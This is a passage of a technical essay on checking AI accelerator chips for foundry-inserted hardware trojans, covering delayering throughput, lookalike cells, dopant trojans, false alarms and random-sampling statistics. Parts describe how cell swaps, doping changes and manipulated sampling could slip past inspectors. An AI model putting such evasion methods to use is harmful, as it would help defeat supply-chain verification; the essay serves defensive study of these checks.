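Suppose a die has 16 layers worth imaging. One ordinary microscope working at the 28 nm chip's rate would need about 55 years to image them all. With 16 copies of the chip and 16 microscopes, the job would take 3.4 years. To finish in a week, the inspector would have to cut up each layer and divide it among about 180 microscopes, nearly 2,900 in total. With 91-beam machines and 3.5 nm pixels, 16 microscopes could finish in two days, and one could finish in about a month. Imaging three samples of every layer would destroy 48 chips instead of 16. Baker and colleagues accept that their approach is expensive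 because it takes more chips and more equipment, some of it more sophisticated.

Some machines for making photolithography masks have about 260,000 electron beams each, so engineers can control a great many beams at once. But those machines only draw patterns. A microscope also has to collect the electrons returning from each beam and keep them separate from those of neighbouring beams, so it is unlikely to have a similar number of beams soon.

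Splitting the layers among copies produces a composite of many chips, which describes a real chip only if all the copies are the same. A larger budget does not remove this limitation. The method works when a foundry is suspected of altering the masks, because every copy would contain the change, but it works badly when only some chips are altered. If one of the 16 copies has a swapped cell in its transistor layer, the inspector will see it only if the laboratory stripped that copy to that layer, a one in 16 chance. To detect occasional tampering, the inspector has to image every layer of each sampled chip, and can save time only by using more beams and more pieces.

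Baker and colleagues also suggest imaging only certain components, such as a block that stores keys and checks software. Imaging one square millimetre would take about 37 hours at the 28 nm chip's rate, so even an ordinary laboratory could do it. But they warn that such a block might be a decoy that the rest of the chip does not use. The inspector would have to trace its connections into the surrounding circuit, which means imaging a larger area and the wiring layers as well.

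### Experiments below 28 nm

Most published work stops at about the node where Puschner and colleagues began to miss changes. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed papers on taking chips apart and found 40 that named the node, excluding those on very old processes. Most dealt with nodes between 180 and 28 nm. Only four covered the next generation, whose transistors have raised fins, and none covered the newest type, whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current nodes.

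*Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025), an article from outside the survey's peer-reviewed papers, describes a way to strip an entire 10 nm chip from the back. The team grinds the silicon to less than 5 micrometres thick and takes an image in which brightness depends on electric charge, which shows the kind of impurity in each region of silicon. A gas then removes the remaining silicon and stops at the insulating trenches between the transistors. The gas also removes the active parts of the transistors, so an inspector can only examine those beforehand.

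A beam of argon ions then wears the wiring away layer by layer. Copper and insulation normally erode at different speeds, but a little water vapour on the surface makes them erode evenly. The atoms that come off emit ultraviolet light whose wavelengths depend on the material, so the operator can tell when the beam has reached the next layer. With a multi-beam microscope, the team could make out individual vias in the lowest wiring layers. But some wires varied in brightness along their length, which made them very difficult for conventional software to trace. Circuits that store charge wore away more slowly than their surroundings and left remnants of the layer above. The team planned to correct this by flooding the surface with electrons to balance the charge.

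This is good evidence that laboratories can strip a 10 nm die and image its layers, but the team did not test whether anyone could find deliberately hidden changes. The charge-sensitive image also partly addresses trojans made by changing impurities, since it shows the broad regions where each kind of transistor sits. Dorschel and colleagues say more sensitive versions of the technique can distinguish some cells that otherwise look identical, but they expect uniformly good images of a whole die to be costly and hard to obtain.

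Software for tracing wires has improved more quickly. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image-recognition model from Meta to pick out metal lines, using images of 48 layers from 14 chips, the newest from the 20 nm node. They counted errors that would change the circuit, such as a break in a wire, a false connection between two wires, or a wire that the software missed or added where none existed. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on other images of the same chips and 5.53% on the seven chips not used in training. The best earlier method they could reproduce had an error rate of 22.25% on the latter seven. Training on all 14 chips lowered the rate to 0.62%.

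Even the lowest of these rates is high for an inspector rebuilding a netlist. If it applied to each wire, a layer with 100 million wires would contain 620,000 errors, any of which could hide a trojan or look like one. The layout file makes the task easier, because the inspector can check each disagreement against the original image. Karadağ and colleagues expect people to keep correcting the output by hand and consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic. Better software also does not shorten the earlier stages of preparing and imaging a chip, which Gehrmann and colleagues say can take weeks to months.

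The published record may understate what is possible. The survey left out technical reports, and according to it, practical use of these methods is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work, where the equipment costs millions of dollars. An American intelligence research agency funded much of the work behind the 10 nm method, under a programme that aimed to analyse 10 nm chips in full. Some governments can therefore probably do better than university laboratories, but they have not published detection rates that a buyer could rely on.

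## What it would mean to prove two chips identical

No two chips are identical down to the atom. A factory controls the average number of impurity atoms in a patch of silicon, but not the exact number in each transistor or where each atom ends up. According to the review *Silicon Quantum Electronics* (2012), these variations make every transistor microscopically different. The number of impurity atoms in a patch follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, so a patch meant to contain 100 will usually contain between 90 and 110. Two such patches have the same number only about 3% of the time, and even then the atoms are in different places.

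Newer types of transistor can largely avoid this source of variation. But *Static and Dynamic Oxide-Trapped-Charge-Induced Variability in Nanoscale CMOS Circuits* (2019) points out that no technology can prevent a few unstable defects in the insulator around a transistor.

Differences also show up in the newest transistors, known as gate-all-around. For *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness in Gate-All-Around (GAA) Transistors* (2025), Karapetyan, Zeltmann and colleagues imaged prototypes from the research centre IMEC. They cut a slice about 38 nm thick, passed an electron beam through it, and computed a three-dimensional image sharp enough to show individual columns of atoms. In one device, the 5 nm channel (the strip of silicon that carries the current) was nearly intact at one depth, but large pieces were missing 10 nm shallower and 10 nm deeper. Even a smooth channel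 surface varied in height by about 0.2 nm, roughly one or two atomic steps. Finished products should vary less than these early prototypes.

This kind of imaging destroys the device and takes about two days from preparing the slice to finishing the image. At two days per transistor, one microscope would need about 900 million years to image a single Rubin compute die.

An inspector therefore has to choose a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. Too narrow a tolerance will fail unaltered chips, but one wide enough to pass them will also pass any malicious change smaller than the tolerance. Two chips that both match a third may also not match each other. If chips A and B differ by just under the tolerance, and so do B and C, then A and C may differ by almost twice as much. An inspector who used each approved chip as the reference for the next could end up approving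 chips that differ greatly from the original.

Manufacturers also make some differences on purpose. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) explains that many chips store serial numbers, secret keys and factory adjustments in antifuses. An antifuse is a one-bit memory element that the manufacturer sets permanently by rupturing a thin layer of oxide. Two chips with different serial numbers should have different antifuses ruptured, so an inspector has to allow for those differences.

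### Same shapes, same circuit, same behaviour

Engineers describe a chip at several levels. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, distinguish the behavioural level (what the circuit does), the structural level (the netlist) and the physical level (the layout). Two chips can be the same at one level and differ at another:

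| What is the same | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | The shapes in every layer, within the tolerance | Impurities and stored bits |
| Netlist | The components and their connections | The size, position and speed of the components, and stored bits |
| Behaviour | The outputs for every possible sequence of inputs | Anything inside the chip that does not affect the outputs |

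A matching image does not establish any of the three. It does not even prove that the geometry is the same, because an image of the transistor layer leaves out the wiring above it. Matching images of every layer would show only that the shapes agree to within the resolution of the images and the tolerance of the comparison.

Matching images do not prove that two chips have the same netlist, because standard cells with different functions can look alike, and impurities can change what a transistor does without changing its shape.

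A chip's behaviour depends on its stored bits as well as its circuit. In slides for a talk on antifuses, Zonenberg (2025) notes that all the bits look the same in an SEM. To read them, the team had to use a focused ion beam, which made voltage differences visible. Two chips with matching SEM images and the same netlist could therefore behave differently because they store different bits.

The netlist is probably the most useful of the three to recover. Design software can often prove that two netlists always give the same outputs, without trying every input. But the proof applies only to the recovered netlist, which describes a different circuit from the one on the chip if the inspector has mistaken one cell for another.

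### Poor images or lookalike cells?

Puschner and colleagues missed three of the six replaced cells on their 28 nm chip, and could not tell whether this was because the images were noisy or because the cells really looked the same. A better microscope would help with the first problem but not the second. Dorschel and colleagues set out to settle the question using the same images.

The researchers described each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To remove noise, they took 50 copies of a type, aligned their vias, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of the copies. This works very well for random errors. If an imaging fault created a false via at the same position in 20% of copies, the chance that it would appear in a majority of the 50 would be less than one in a million. The researchers also checked every pattern by eye and corrected fewer than 10% of them.

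They then compared the patterns in pairs. If one pattern has a vias, the other has b, and m vias match, the similarity score is

m / (a + b − m)

The score is 1 if every via matches and 0 if none do. Two vias match if they are less than half the chip's minimum feature spacing apart. In one example, two versions of an OR gate have 13 and 15 vias. Twelve pairs match and 4 vias have no match, so the score is 12/16, or 0.75.

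The researchers scored only pairs of the same width, since a cell of another width would not fit in the same place, and only pairs with different functions. The last column of this table adds up their counts of the cells involved:

| Node | Mean similarity | Indistinguishable pairs of cell types | Cells on the chip that belong to such a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 8,298 (1.8%) |
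| 65 nm | 0.373 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 31 (0.003%) |
| 28 nm | 0.5 | 5 | 9,631 (0.7%) |

Higher scores mean the cells are more alike. One sentence in the paper describes the 28 nm scores as lower, but its charts and figures show that they are higher.

Nearly all the lookalike pairs are logical opposites, which Dorschel and colleagues call "invisible inversions". Four of the five pairs at 28 nm each consist of an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth pair, like the pair at 90 nm, consists of a gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and a gate that outputs 1 when they agree. At 40 nm, the two cells supply a constant 1 and a constant 0.

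The researchers conclude that both explanations are partly right. The 28 nm images were noisier, but the cells looked more alike even after averaging removed most of the noise. Better images would therefore help but not solve the problem.

Dorschel and colleagues also predict that cells will become harder to distinguish at smaller nodes. The evidence is thin, because mean similarity hardly changes between 90 and 40 nm, so the trend depends on a single 28 nm library. The 90 nm chip also has a larger share of its cells in an indistinguishable pair than the 28 nm chip. They mention another group's analysis of a 55 nm library, which found many similar cells but no indistinguishable ones. It is still unknown whether cells are harder to distinguish in the 3 nm libraries used in AI accelerators.

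### Running the original test again

Dorschel and colleagues also changed the rule for raising an alarm. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it looked too different from its expected type. The new software flags a cell only if another type fits it clearly better. A stray bright spot makes a cell fit every type less well, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm. The researchers tried the new rule on the 24 replaced cells from the original experiment:

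| Node | Found in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing. According to the paper's text, false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but its table shows a decrease on only two. The large increase at 65 nm came from bright artefacts that the software wrongly identified as vias. The older method compares whole images and is less affected by such artefacts, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together.

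This test was easier than the original one. The researchers developed their method on the same published images, and one of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had chosen the changes in 2023. The replacements were also random, and evidently none swapped a cell for an indistinguishable one.

A harder test used only the ten most similar pairs of cell types at each node. For every copy of one type in a pair, the researchers acted as if the layout file specified the other type, and checked whether the software detected the mismatch. At 90 nm, it missed almost none except in the most similar pair. At 65 nm, it missed about a fifth or less in eight pairs and about half in the other two. At 28 nm, it missed a very large share in the five indistinguishable pairs and a much smaller share in the other five.

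Better software could not tell apart the two cell types in any of those five pairs. The software scores each type by how probable the observed vias would be if the cell were of that type. Two types with the same vias get equal probabilities, so the software can only guess between them. Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled person would do better with the same images.

They also showed that such swaps can do serious harm. In the layout of a small processor, swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, was enough to give every program full privileges. Huang's estimate for defeating memory protection was far higher, at 10 to 100 added cells. But the change is always active, so anyone who tested the processor's protections would notice it. A trojan that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more swaps. The researchers did not manufacture the altered designs.

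### Leaving out the ambiguous cells

A designer can prevent these swaps by excluding any cell that has an indistinguishable counterpart. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would look different from the cell it replaced, so an inspector could find it. At 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types, each with eight variants. Design software built the same processor from the remaining cells, with penalties of 0.013% in area, 0.047% in timing and 0.022% in power.

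If an 800 mm² die needed the same proportion of extra area, that would be about 0.1 mm². The effect on timing is harder to extrapolate, because the test processor was designed to run at only 50 MHz. An AI accelerator runs at more than 1,000 MHz and has less time to spare in each clock cycle, so losing a few fast cells might affect it more. Even so, the remedy adds little overhead, and a designer has to analyse each cell library only once. A designer with access to the foundry's detailed library files wouldn't need to take a chip apart to do this.

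The remedy doesn't help someone who has already bought a chip. That buyer would need the layout file just to find out which cells the designer used. Dorschel and colleagues also ask foundries to give every cell in future libraries a unique via pattern, which would protect every customer without relying on each designer to take the precaution.

In this study, "indistinguishable" means only that two cells could not be told apart in images taken from the back of the chip. Stripping a chip from the front and imaging its lowest metal layer might distinguish some of these cells, but would show little or no difference between the two gates in the 90 nm pair. The method works less well for cells with few vias and for cell types with only a few copies to average. The study also did not include electrical tests, which might catch some swaps, or attacks other than swaps.

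### Changes in doping

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so a factory adds impurities to it, a process called doping. Some impurities give the silicon extra electrons (n-type) and others leave it short of them (p-type). The arrangement of the two types determines how a transistor responds to a voltage. The impurity atoms replace silicon atoms in the crystal, so they do not create a new shape. They are also sparse, at about one for every 242 silicon atoms according to *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014).

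A foundry can change what a circuit does while leaving every wire, via and gate in place, so no geometric tolerance, however strict, would catch the change. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues demonstrated this on two circuit designs in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) by changing the type of impurity in a few transistors. They argued that such a change would escape both microscope inspection and comparison with a golden chip. They accepted that special equipment might reveal the type of impurity, but thought it impractical to check millions of transistors this way.

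A year later, Sugawara and colleagues showed that an ordinary SEM can reveal the difference through a technique called passive voltage contrast. At a suitable energy, the electron beam knocks out more electrons than it delivers, which leaves the surface positively charged. If a contact connects to a large conducting region of silicon, electrons flow in from that region and cancel much of the charge. If it connects to a small one, the charge builds up and pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so fewer reach the detector and the contact looks darker. Doping determines the size of the region and therefore the brightness of the contact.

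The team tested this on a chip made with a 180 nm process, which contained 100 cells in ten configurations that differed only in their doping. They polished the chip down to the contacts, where the SEM showed clear differences in brightness and an optical microscope showed almost none. This is good evidence that doping changes can be seen, though the chip was far older than today's accelerators and the team knew where the differences were.

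Sugawara and colleagues estimated that the extra work amounts to imaging one more layer, which takes about as much work as imaging the lowest metal layer. But telling apart all four combinations of impurity type and surrounding silicon takes four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. At the lower magnification, each image covered about 5,000 square micrometres, so an 800 mm² die would need about 160,000 images, or up to 2.6 million at the higher magnification. The smaller transistors of a leading-edge chip would require even more. Dubrova and colleagues wrote in 2015 that detecting doping changes is possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially for large designs on advanced nodes.

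Later work has extended the technique to newer chips. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* includes an image of an Opteron processor with doping visible across an area about 0.8 mm wide. An 800 mm² die has about 1,250 times that area. The charge-sensitive images that DiBattista and colleagues took of a 10 nm chip rely on the same effect, but locating broad regions of doping is easier than checking the impurities within each transistor.

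Contamination can spoil this kind of image. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes an instrument that strips and images a chip without exposing it to air in between. The instrument produced clear images of a memory chip, but it is meant for finding short circuits and faulty insulation.

Lasers might reveal doping while leaving the wiring intact, since the amount of light silicon reflects depends partly on its doping. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) proposes looking for altered transistors this way. The idea remains untested because the team could not alter the doping of its finished chips.

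Trippel and colleagues argue that electrical tests after manufacture would find these changes anyway, because doping trojans are too simple and give an attacker too little control to escape them. This is reasonable for a circuit whose correct outputs the tester knows, since a test that expects a 0 will fail if a doping change fixes that signal at 1. It is less convincing for a random number generator, which has no single correct output. Becker and colleagues, who designed the weakened generator that still passed its built-in self-test, found that its output would also pass a standard set of tests for randomness.

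### False alarms in a billion cells

On the 28 nm chip, Puschner and colleagues' software raised 360 false alarms among 1,467,851 cells, or about one for every 4,100 cells. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. A billion cells is a low figure for an AI accelerator. At 30 transistors per cell, the 168 billion transistors on one Rubin compute die would make 5.6 billion cells, although much of the die is memory.

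If ten of the billion cells were malicious replacements and the software caught them all, only about one alarm in 24,500 would be real. Dorschel and colleagues' method would reduce the total number of alarms to about 74,000, if the software for finding added cells performed as before. But if the images had artefacts like those on the 65 nm chip, it would raise more than 8 million alarms.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real changes go undetected. If the scores of unaltered cells follow a bell curve, one false alarm per 4,100 cells corresponds to a threshold about 3.5 standard deviations from the average, and one per billion corresponds to a threshold of 6. A replacement that shifted the score by 5 standard deviations would trigger an alarm 93% of the time at the lower threshold, but only 16% of the time at the higher one. Dust can cause false alarms at any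 threshold, because a covered cell can look completely wrong.

Imaging a second copy of the chip would help much more, since dust rarely lands on the same cell in both copies. If false alarms on the two copies were independent, only about 60 cells in a billion would trigger false alarms on both, and the inspector could check those in an hour or two. But an inspector who ignored every alarm that appeared on only one copy would miss any real change made to just one of them.

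Indistinguishable cells would remain a problem, because they look the same on every copy. If they made up 0.7% of the cells, as on the 28 nm chip, a billion-cell chip would have about 6.6 million of them. The inspector could flag them all, which would make any other alarm hard to find, or pass them all and miss any swap among them.

For the cells that do differ, Dorschel and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much better their expected type fits than the best alternative. People can then check the most doubtful cells first and continue until the budget runs out. This makes the best use of limited time, but the budget then determines how large a change can go unnoticed.

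### When both chips carry the same flaw

Suppose an inspector solved all these problems and showed that two chips had the same geometry, netlist and behaviour. This would rule out a change to only one of them, but not the same change to both. Say the inspector initially gave a 90% chance that both chips were clean, a 5% chance that only one was altered and a 5% chance that both had the same alteration. A perfect match would rule out the second possibility and raise the chance of a shared alteration from 5% to 5.3%.

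Comparing either chip with the layout file could expose a flaw introduced by the masks, but finding a flaw in the design requires reviewing the design itself. Baker and colleagues therefore list developing carefully vetted, open-source security circuits for AI chips separately from matching a scanned layout to its description. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) considers threats from design through to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

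The same difficulty can arise within a single chip. Dorschel and colleagues build their reference pattern for each cell type from 50 copies on the chip they are inspecting. If a foundry had altered every copy in the same way, the reference would include the alteration, and every copy would match it. An inspector could avoid this by taking the reference patterns from the cell library, but the library often comes from the foundry.

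## What a random sample of destroyed chips shows about the rest

Delayering destroys chips, so an inspector can use it on only part of a delivery. Baker and colleagues include delayering a random sample among their options for securing AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors pick a small number of finished chips at random and confirm that they match the intended design. How much inspectors can learn from a small sample depends mostly on how many chips the attacker altered.

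### Counting the samples that miss

Suppose a batch has N chips, K of them altered, and the inspector destroys n. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, and C(N − K, n) of them contain no altered chip. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

When the sample is a small part of the batch, taking one chip out hardly changes the odds for the next, so the chance is close to

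1 − (1 − K/N)^n

Vets face the same problem with shipments of live animals. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* starts from the same exact calculation, with infected animals in place of altered chips.

The table applies the exact formula to a batch of 100,000 chips. It assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines.

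| Altered chips in the batch | Chance of catching one by destroying 100 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 298 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1 |

The approximation is close enough for 100 altered chips, where it gives 2,995, but it fails at the top of the table. For a single altered chip it gives about 300,000, three times the size of the batch. With only one altered chip, the exact chance of destroying it is n/N, so the inspector has to destroy 95% of the batch to have a 95% chance of destroying that chip.

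Small batches are especially hard to check this way. *TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) compares batches of 100,000 and 10,000 chips, each with 0.05% of the chips altered. For a 99% chance of finding an altered chip, an inspector would have to destroy about 8.8% of the larger batch and about 60% of the smaller one. These percentages come from the exact formula; the paper's own figures, 8% and 58%, are slightly low. The number of chips destroyed is similar, at roughly 8,800 and 6,000, but 6,000 is most of the smaller batch.

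Laboratory time also limits the sample size. At the speed ZEISS gives for its older 91-beam microscope, imaging 16 layers of an 800 mm² die takes about a month. A laboratory with ten of these microscopes could image about 114 chips a year, so 2,950 chips would take about 26 years. For AI accelerators, a sample of around 100 therefore seems more realistic than one of several thousand.

### When the laboratory misses the change

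Let s be the chance that the laboratory recognises an altered chip when it examines one. An altered chip now gives the attacker away only if the inspector picks it and the laboratory also recognises it. The chance of success becomes approximately

1 − (1 − sK/N)^n

*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses a version of this calculation that also allows for false alarms.

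If s is 0.5 and the batch has 100 altered chips, an inspector must destroy about 5,900 chips instead of 2,950 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one altered chip. If only one chip is altered, no sample gives a 95% chance, because destroying all 100,000 chips would still give only a 50% chance of detecting it. If s is zero, the expression equals zero for every n, so the inspector could destroy the entire batch without detecting any altered chips.

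This version of the formula also treats each miss as independent of the others. That is reasonable for dust, which lands on different cells on different chips. If dust left the laboratory with only a 50% chance of seeing a change that was present on every chip, examining five chips would raise the chance to 97%. The assumption fails for lookalike cells, such as the pairs that Dorschel and colleagues found, because a laboratory that can't see a particular swap on one chip won't see it on any other. So if the inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker chose an invisible swap, the overall chance of detection can't exceed 50%, whatever the sample size.

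Larger samples also bring more false alarms. Suppose the laboratory wrongly flags one clean chip in 1,000. A sample of 2,950 from a completely clean batch would then have about a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Vets can usually ignore this problem when they certify a country's cattle as free of a disease, because somebody follows up every positive result until it is confirmed or refuted (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). A positive result is much harder to follow up when the test has destroyed the chip.

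### One mask or a few wafers

A change to a mask appears on every chip made from it, so K equals N and destroying a single chip is enough if the laboratory can see the change. The same is true of a change that design software makes to the layout before the masks are made. An attacker who can edit the layout file but doesn't control production can't keep the altered chips away from the inspector. Wu and colleagues consider destructive testing ideal for detecting changes like these.

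*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) points out that a foundry could make a second version of a mask and use it for only part of a batch, if the reward was worth the cost. Its example is a supply of smart cards for logging in to bank accounts, where a few altered cards could bring in a lot of money. The foundry would not need to track the altered cards, because an attack could later take effect on all of them automatically. Wu and colleagues add that a maker of design software with close ties to a foundry might arrange the same thing.

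*DoD Microelectronics* (2022), military guidance from the US National Security Agency, also covers such attacks. Its criteria for how precisely an attacker can aim an attack include whether it affects only a subset of systems.

Ashok and colleagues conclude that destroying a few chips cannot show that the rest of a batch is free of trojans. They propose measuring the magnetic field above every chip with a diamond sensor instead. In their tests on a reprogrammable chip, the smallest trojan trigger they could detect took up 0.5% of the logic. A trojan of 100 cells would take up a far smaller share of an AI accelerator, so the chips that weren't destroyed would still be unchecked for changes that small.

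If altered chips are likely to come in groups, an inspector can do better than a simple random draw by taking one die from every wafer. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 dies of 800 mm², so 100,000 dies need nearly 1,700 wafers. Suppose a foundry used its second mask on one whole wafer. One die from every wafer would be certain to include an altered die, while the same number drawn at random from the whole batch would include one only about 64% of the time. But the inspector needs to know which wafer each die came from, and the foundry keeps those records. The foundry could also switch masks partway through a wafer, in which case the one die taken from it might be unaltered.

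Grouping works against an inspector who samples for convenience. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, warns that animals from the same herd tend to resemble one another, so testing many animals from a few herds reveals less than testing the same number from many herds. The usual correction divides the sample size by

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number tested per herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match. Chips in a shipping box could behave like a herd. Suppose 1,000 altered chips fill ten boxes out of 1,000. An inspector who draws 100 chips from the whole delivery has a 63% chance of catching one. An inspector who opens ten boxes and takes ten chips from each has a chance of only 9.6%, because D is 10 and the 100 chips are worth no more than ten.

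In addition to the random sample, the inspector should examine any chips that there is reason to suspect, such as those with odd electrical test results or those from a lot that a foundry employee has reported. Veterinarians call this risk-based sampling. If a tip made altered chips ten times as likely to enter the sample, the inspector would need to destroy only about a tenth as many. The random sample is still necessary because an attacker might plant a false tip.

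### How many altered chips does the attacker need?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips fitted with an extra processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip has been used. As one of several safeguards, they suggest extensive tests on a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would land in the sample is

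1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

Their footnote mislabels this expression as the chance that no altered device is sampled, which is actually the remaining 37%. The calculation depends only on the sampling rate and the number of altered devices, not on the total number produced.

The 63% is only the chance that the sample includes an altered device, and the laboratory could still miss the trojan. Aarne and Petrie would allow the laboratory to save money by imaging only a random subset of the sample. If it imaged one sampled device in ten, its chance of imaging an altered one would fall to about 9.5%. The other tests might still catch some alterations, but a dormant trojan could pass them.

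Aarne and Petrie say the number of chips an attacker would have to compromise depends on the purpose. Breaking a rule on AI development would take many, since training a powerful model occupies thousands of chips. Breaking a rule on how people use or adapt an existing model could start with a few, and copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one. A random sample of one chip in 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if there are 3,000 of them, but a 0.1% chance if there is only one. For rarer alterations, Aarne and Petrie rely on oversight of production and other safeguards.

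Random delivery can narrow this gap. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that an accomplice in the factory can't send the altered ones to a chosen buyer. Suppose the attacker is a customer who will receive 1,000 of the 100,000 chips and needs at least one altered chip. If the accomplice alters a single chip, this customer has a 1% chance of getting it. Altering more chips raises that chance, but also makes the inspector more likely to find one. If the inspector destroys 100 chips, the attacker does best with about 240 altered chips, and gets one without being caught about 72% of the time. If the inspector destroys 1,000, the attacker's best chance drops to about 25%.

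A 1% sample could be a real obstacle even to an attacker who needs only one altered chip, if that chip must end up in a particular place. It would be much less of an obstacle to an attacker willing to spy on whichever customer receives the chip.

### Ways to defeat the draw

All these figures hold only if every chip is equally likely to enter the sample. If the seller chooses the sample, or can predict the inspector's choice, the seller can keep altered chips out of it, and a larger sample won't help. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, suggests listing every chip in a public register and then using a public source of random numbers to select some for destruction. The list has to come first because a seller who knew the numbers in advance could arrange it around them.

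The choice of laboratory needs to be random too. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on making secure hardware trustworthy, proposes assigning chips to laboratories at random so that a manufacturer can't send an altered chip to a laboratory that would hide the alteration. If a quarter of the laboratories were dishonest, three-quarters of the altered chips in the sample would go to honest ones, which has the same effect as lowering s by a quarter.

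The formula also assumes a fixed batch. A sample drawn in January contains no chips made in March, and an attacker can wait for the inspector to finish before altering anything. A chip that never appears in the register can't be sampled. The inspector could treat each new lot as a separate batch, but would then have to destroy many more chips. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered chips in a lot of 10,000, the inspector would have to destroy about 2,590. For ten such lots, that comes to about 25,900 chips, compared with 2,950 if the inspector could treat all 100,000 chips, including the 100 altered ones, as one batch.

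A sample is evidence about the remaining chips only if nobody can replace them after the inspector draws it. Even if the sample is clean, someone could still replace or alter the rest at the packaging plant if the inspector sampled bare dies, or on the way to the data centre if the inspector sampled packaged chips. The National Security Agency's August 2026 guidance for custom military chips covers tampering at every stage from design requirements to delivery, including testing, wafer cutting and packaging, according to a summary by Rambus, a chip technology company.

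Aarne and Petrie recommend moving devices between sites in tamper-evident packaging. The inspector could also draw the sample as late as possible, from chips already at the data centre. This would leave less time for a swap, but the owner would have to pull chips out of working servers and might lose the expensive package around each one.

A seller could also cheat by replacing any altered chip drawn for inspection with a clean one that has the same serial number. A message signed with the chip's secret key is weak evidence of identity if the manufacturer installed the key, because the manufacturer may have put a copy in the clean chip. The laboratory also loses access to the key once it has taken the chip apart. The serial number may survive longer, since Zonenberg and colleagues read stored bits from a dismantled chip, but a foundry can give two chips the same number. The workshop notes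 mention watermarking the silicon as another possible way to link the remains to the original chip, but don't work out how.

An inspector can avoid most of these problems by taking the chips off the shelf in person and staying with them until the laboratory has finished. That may be enough if the buyer only wants to convince itself. It is not enough to convince others, such as a rival state or customers who will send the buyer secret data, because the buyer and the manufacturer might be working together. The workshop notes reject sampling by the buyer for this reason.

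### Disputes over a chip that is gone

A laboratory that reports a trojan has usually destroyed the only chip it can be sure contained one. Flashbots points out that nobody can inspect the chip again, and that the microscope images don't show which chip they came from. A dishonest laboratory could frame the manufacturer by faking the images or photographing a different chip. A lazy one could report that a chip was clean without examining it.

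If the change was in the masks, every chip in the batch would have it, and examining a second chip would confirm the finding. If only some chips were altered, the second would probably be clean. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 chips were altered and the laboratory had found one. The next chip drawn at random would have about one chance in 1,000 of being altered, and the inspector would have to destroy about 700 more for an even chance of finding another. A true report of a rare trojan would therefore be hard to distinguish from a false one until many more chips had been destroyed.

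The laboratory would at least know where to look on the other chips. An X-ray scan of that one spot could be practical, and engineers could design an electrical test for the circuit they had found. These checks would help most with added cells or altered wiring and least with a swap between two lookalike cells.

The workshop notes raise the question of whether a laboratory could stop partway through dismantling a chip and keep the rest as evidence. This seems workable for an accusation, because a laboratory that sees a suspicious cell can leave that layer in place and invite others to image it. The manufacturer could still argue that the half-dismantled chip was not one of its own. A laboratory can't stop partway if it wants to declare a chip clean, because it must first remove every layer, which leaves only the images as evidence.

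Flashbots suggests that microscopes could sign their images, as secure chips sign messages, which would make the images harder to fake. Somebody would then have to trust the microscope's own chips. The workshop notes suggest doing the analysis in public, as some places recount votes. Rival parties could watch the inspector open the package, follow the chip from one machine to the next, and keep their own copies of the images. Public analysis looks more practical for a sample of a few dozen chips, although a manufacturer might object to its rivals seeing the layout.

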